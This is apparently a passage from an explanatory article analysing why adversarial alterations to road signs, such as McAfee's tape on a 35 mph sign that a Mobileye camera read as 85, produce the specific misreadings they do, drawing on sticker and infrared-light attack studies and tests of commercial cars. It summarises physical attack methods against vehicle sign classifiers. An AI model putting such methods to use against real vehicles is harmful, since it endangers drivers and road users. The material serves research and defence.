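McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Both companies showed interest, but neither announced a plan to fix existing cars. Mobileye said its more recent cameras dealt with such cases. McAfee could not fool a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera, though it describes this testing as very limited. Audi, Mazda and Nissan had also sold cars with the EyeQ3, but Stumpf found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on those.

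Mobileye disputed that the tape was an attack. Its spokesperson suggested to MIT Technology Review that a person could also read the altered sign as 85. If so, the tape would not count as an adversarial perturbation. McAfee says many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it, but someone who overlooks the tape might read either 35 or 85. Neither company cites a test of what drivers read.

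### Why 85 rather than another number

The tape changes a small area from white to black, as an L0 attack does, and visibly extends a stroke. It has little in common with the noise-like perturbations that fool most MNIST networks.

In the seven-segment model, a simple reason for the 85 is that black tape can add to a black digit but can't remove any of it. The table shows the changes needed to turn the 3 in 35 into each other possible first digit.

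| Number | Bars to add to the 3 | Bars to remove from the 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 3 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | 2 |
| 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 65 | 2 | 1 |
| 75 | 0 | 2 |
| 85 | 2 | 0 |
| 95 (not a US limit) | 1 | 0 |

Adding ink can turn a 3 into only an 8 or a 9, because no other digit contains every bar of a 3. No US road has a limit of 95, which leaves 85. Similarity alone would not have singled out 85, because even with 95 excluded, 25, 55 and 75 are also two bars away from 35. This argument about adding ink is the same one used to predict JSMA's hard and easy targets.

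This is an inference about a model that nobody outside Mobileye could inspect, and the tape's placement does not support it. Turning a 3 into an 8 requires adding the two left-hand bars that close the loops, but the tape only lengthens the middle bar, which a 3 already has. The seven-segment model would therefore still classify the taped digit as a perfect 3.

A real network could use finer features than whole bars, such as ink halfway up the left edge, where the two loops of an 8 meet and a 3 is usually blank. A 5 or a 6 can also have ink there, but neither has the upper-right curve that a 3 and an 8 share. A network that combined these features might classify a digit as an 8 even with its loops open.

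A classifier that only compared pixels could make the same error, since the tape puts ink where an 8 has ink and a 3 doesn't. We therefore can't use the McAfee result to distinguish the stroke explanation from the geometric one. The third explanation fits less well, because a plain black strip has little room for a faint pattern. That explanation may still apply to the original four stickers, which McAfee had designed for a different classifier.

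That classifier read 45 where the Tesla's camera read 85. McAfee may have chosen 45 as the target, since it describes at least one of these lab attacks as targeted. If so, the result isn't evidence against resemblance, even though a 4 differs from a 3 by three bars.

### How a list of permitted signs narrows the errors

According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019), most commercial sign-recognition systems in 2019 could report only speed limits. Such a system can misread a 35 only as another speed limit, whatever the altered sign looks like. If it also reads the final 5 correctly, it can make only seven errors among two-digit US limits. Picking one of these at random would give 85 about 14% of the time, so a single test that produced 85 is weak evidence that the camera confused a 3 with an 8 because of their shapes.

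Removing a number from the list can correct an error instead of producing a different one. When Tian and colleagues removed dogs from their classifier's categories, it labelled more than half of the affected cats correctly. A camera that would have read the taped sign as 95 might have read it as 35 if 95 was unavailable. The list explains why the answer was not 95, but the tape must still have made 85 score higher than 35.

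The list could also give more weight to common limits. According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), 85 mph limits are uncommon. A system that used this weighting would need stronger evidence to read a sign as 85 than as 45. Either the EyeQ3 did not weight limits this way, or the tape gave it strong evidence of an 8.

In a statement printed in CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Mobileye said it had designed the system to support human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would also rely on other data, such as crowdsourced maps. A map that gave the limit as 35 would expose the error, but it wouldn't stop the camera from misreading the sign.

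Morgulis and colleagues tested a production car with printed speed-limit signs, each altered to make the car report a particular wrong limit. About 40% of the signs worked on almost every lap, including some that made the system freeze for about a minute. The researchers had selected the signs from about 1,500 candidates, keeping mainly those that reliably fooled a substitute classifier. The test shows that a real car could confuse one limit with another, but because the researchers chose every target, it doesn't show which limits the car would confuse most readily.

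### What distance and blur might add

A strip of tape that looks small up close may alter the digit more in a camera image taken from far away. Suppose the 3 is 10 inches tall and covers 40 pixels from top to bottom. The 2-inch tape is then 8 pixels long. If the openings above and below it on the left are also 2 inches tall, they are 8 pixels tall and easy to see. At four times the distance, the whole digit is 10 pixels tall and each opening is only 2. Slight blur would mix the white of the openings with the black above and below them, turning the left side of the 3 grey, as if the loops were partly closed.

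The tape stays the same size in this example. It divides the open left side of the 3 into two small gaps, which blur hides more easily than one large gap. The same loss of detail may explain why classifiers swap 6s and 8s on house numbers. McAfee's account does not test this idea. One test would be to compare the camera's readings at several distances with what people read from equally blurred pictures.

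### A stop sign read as "speed limit 45"

The best-known attack on road signs produced an error that resemblance doesn't explain. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier label it "speed limit 45". A US stop sign is a red octagon with a word on it, while a speed-limit sign is a white rectangle with a number. The stickers worked in all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary test, and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

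The two attacks differed in what the researchers could choose.

| | Taped 35 | Stickered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 85 | Speed limit 45 |
| Chosen in advance? | Unclear | Yes |
| Access to the model | Only the car's response | Full access to the network |
| Alteration | One strip, left after removing other stickers | Several stickers in calculated positions |
| Permitted answers | Mobileye's own list | 17 common US signs |

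McAfee calls its result a targeted misclassification, but does not describe choosing 85 beforehand. Eykholt and colleagues picked "speed limit 45" and calculated stickers that would produce it. Their result shows that an attacker with enough freedom can make a classifier mistake a sign for a dissimilar one, which is consistent with the finding that untargeted attacks tend to produce confusion between similar signs.

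Eykholt and colleagues also attacked a network trained on German signs, using stickers to try to make it read a stop sign as a speed limit of 80. They succeeded from 12 of 15 positions. In nine of those 12, the network's second choice was another speed limit, usually 100. Only seven of the 42 labels other than 80 are speed limits, so if the second choices had been spread evenly across the labels, about two of the 12 would have been speed limits. The stickers apparently raised the scores of several speed limits together, which would be expected if their class vectors overlap. However, the similarity here is between the second choice and the target, and neither looks like a stop sign.

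Another attack by Eykholt and colleagues aimed to make the network read a right-turn warning as a stop sign. It failed in four of 15 positions, and in three of those four the network answered "Added Lane", which is also a warning sign. They suggest that warning signs look so alike that a small change is enough to make the network confuse them.

Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled it. A car must first find the sign in a whole scene, using a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a response to an early version of their work, and its title states the result. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had aimed to fool classifiers, and that an improved version of their attack did work on a detector.

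### Whether newer attacks produce similar numbers

Some recent attacks use light instead of stickers. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a spinning display in front of a German 30 km/h sign. Its near-infrared light is invisible to people, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as red, purple or magenta. They did not aim for a particular wrong answer, so the errors reflect the classifiers' tendencies as well as the pattern of light.

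In computer simulations, displays smaller than the main 30 cm version most often made a classifier read the 30 as another speed limit, 50. In daytime tests with real displays, the most common wrong answer was usually "No Vehicles". These tests covered two classifiers, four display sizes, two patterns and four distances, and 61 combinations produced at least some errors on the 30 sign. "No Vehicles" was the most common wrong answer in 40 of those combinations, and another speed limit was in only four. In three of those four, the classifier misread fewer than one frame in five. If errors were spread evenly over all 42 wrong labels, the other speed limits would receive about one in six.

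The German "No Vehicles" sign is a white disc with a red border and nothing inside, so a 30 sign could look very like it if light hid the number. But "No Vehicles" was also the most common wrong answer in 13 of 16 tests with a stop sign, which has a different shape and colour. The display's glowing disc may have looked more like "No Vehicles" to the classifiers than either sign did.

Distance often made this attack stronger. With the 10 cm display showing a full circle, one classifier made no errors at 5 metres and misread every frame at 10, 15 and 20 metres. Another light attack became weaker with distance. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used rapid flickering to put coloured stripes in the camera's image, and attributes the weaker effect at long range partly to fainter light and less distinct stripes. Low resolution therefore doesn't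 help every attack, because it can blur the alteration as well as the sign.

The attackers chose the targets in the stripe attack, but an 80 sign was clearly easier to turn into similar signs than into unrelated ones. The paper lists only targets that conflicted in meaning with the real sign and that the attack could reach fairly reliably with full access to the network. Without that access, the attack made the network read the 80 sign as the chosen speed limit in 71% of frames for 60 and up to 100% for 30. For six of the nine signs unrelated to speed limits, it succeeded in 16% of frames or fewer.

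A 30 sign did not show the same preference. It was read as 80 in 99.9% of frames, "Keep right" in 99.6%, 50 in 94.1%, "Children crossing" in 92.3%, and 60 in only 25.9%. The digit results fit the seven-segment model only in part. The low figure for 60 agrees with the model, because a 6 is further from a 3 than an 8 or a 5 is. But 60 was also the hardest of the four targets to reach from the 80 sign, even though a 6 is closer to an 8 than any other target digit is.

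Stickers can also make a classifier misread many different signs as the same one. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), black and white stickers that worked on a range of US signs most often made a classifier report a pedestrian crossing. The researchers could not explain why. Universal perturbations similarly led classifiers to give many different photographs the same dominant labels.

Newer defences have not removed the problem. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested four networks on German signs with printed patches designed to fool another network. Accuracy fell from 96–99% on ordinary signs to 50–67% on patched ones. Their training method, which uses written descriptions of the signs and similarities between their names, recovered two to five percentage points. Since "speed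 limit 30" and "speed limit 50" have similar names, the method might also make more of the remaining errors confusions between similar limits. The comparison counts only correct answers, so it doesn't test this.

### Tests of commercial cars

Cars on sale have proved harder to fool than research classifiers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sticker attacks on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked, both on one car's recognition of stop signs. The original papers had reported that these attacks fooled other models 51.6% of the time on average.

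None of the 18 combinations with a 25 mph sign worked. The attacks aimed to hide the sign, but Wang and colleagues counted any failure to display it correctly as a successful attack, including showing 45 instead of 25. This is better evidence about newer cars than McAfee's brief test of one 2020 model, although we may learn little from stickers designed to hide a 25 about the effect of a strip of tape that lengthens a stroke in a 3.

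Wang and colleagues also found one reason why fooling a classifier may not fool the car. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for one second, and still had it stored a minute after the researchers hid it. They deleted it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while a fake sign needs to work only once.

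Wang and colleagues did not test whether a car keeps a misread number or replaces it with a later reading. If the car keeps its first reading, one blurred view from far away could set the limit at 85, but if later readings replace it, the clearer view close to the sign could restore the 35.
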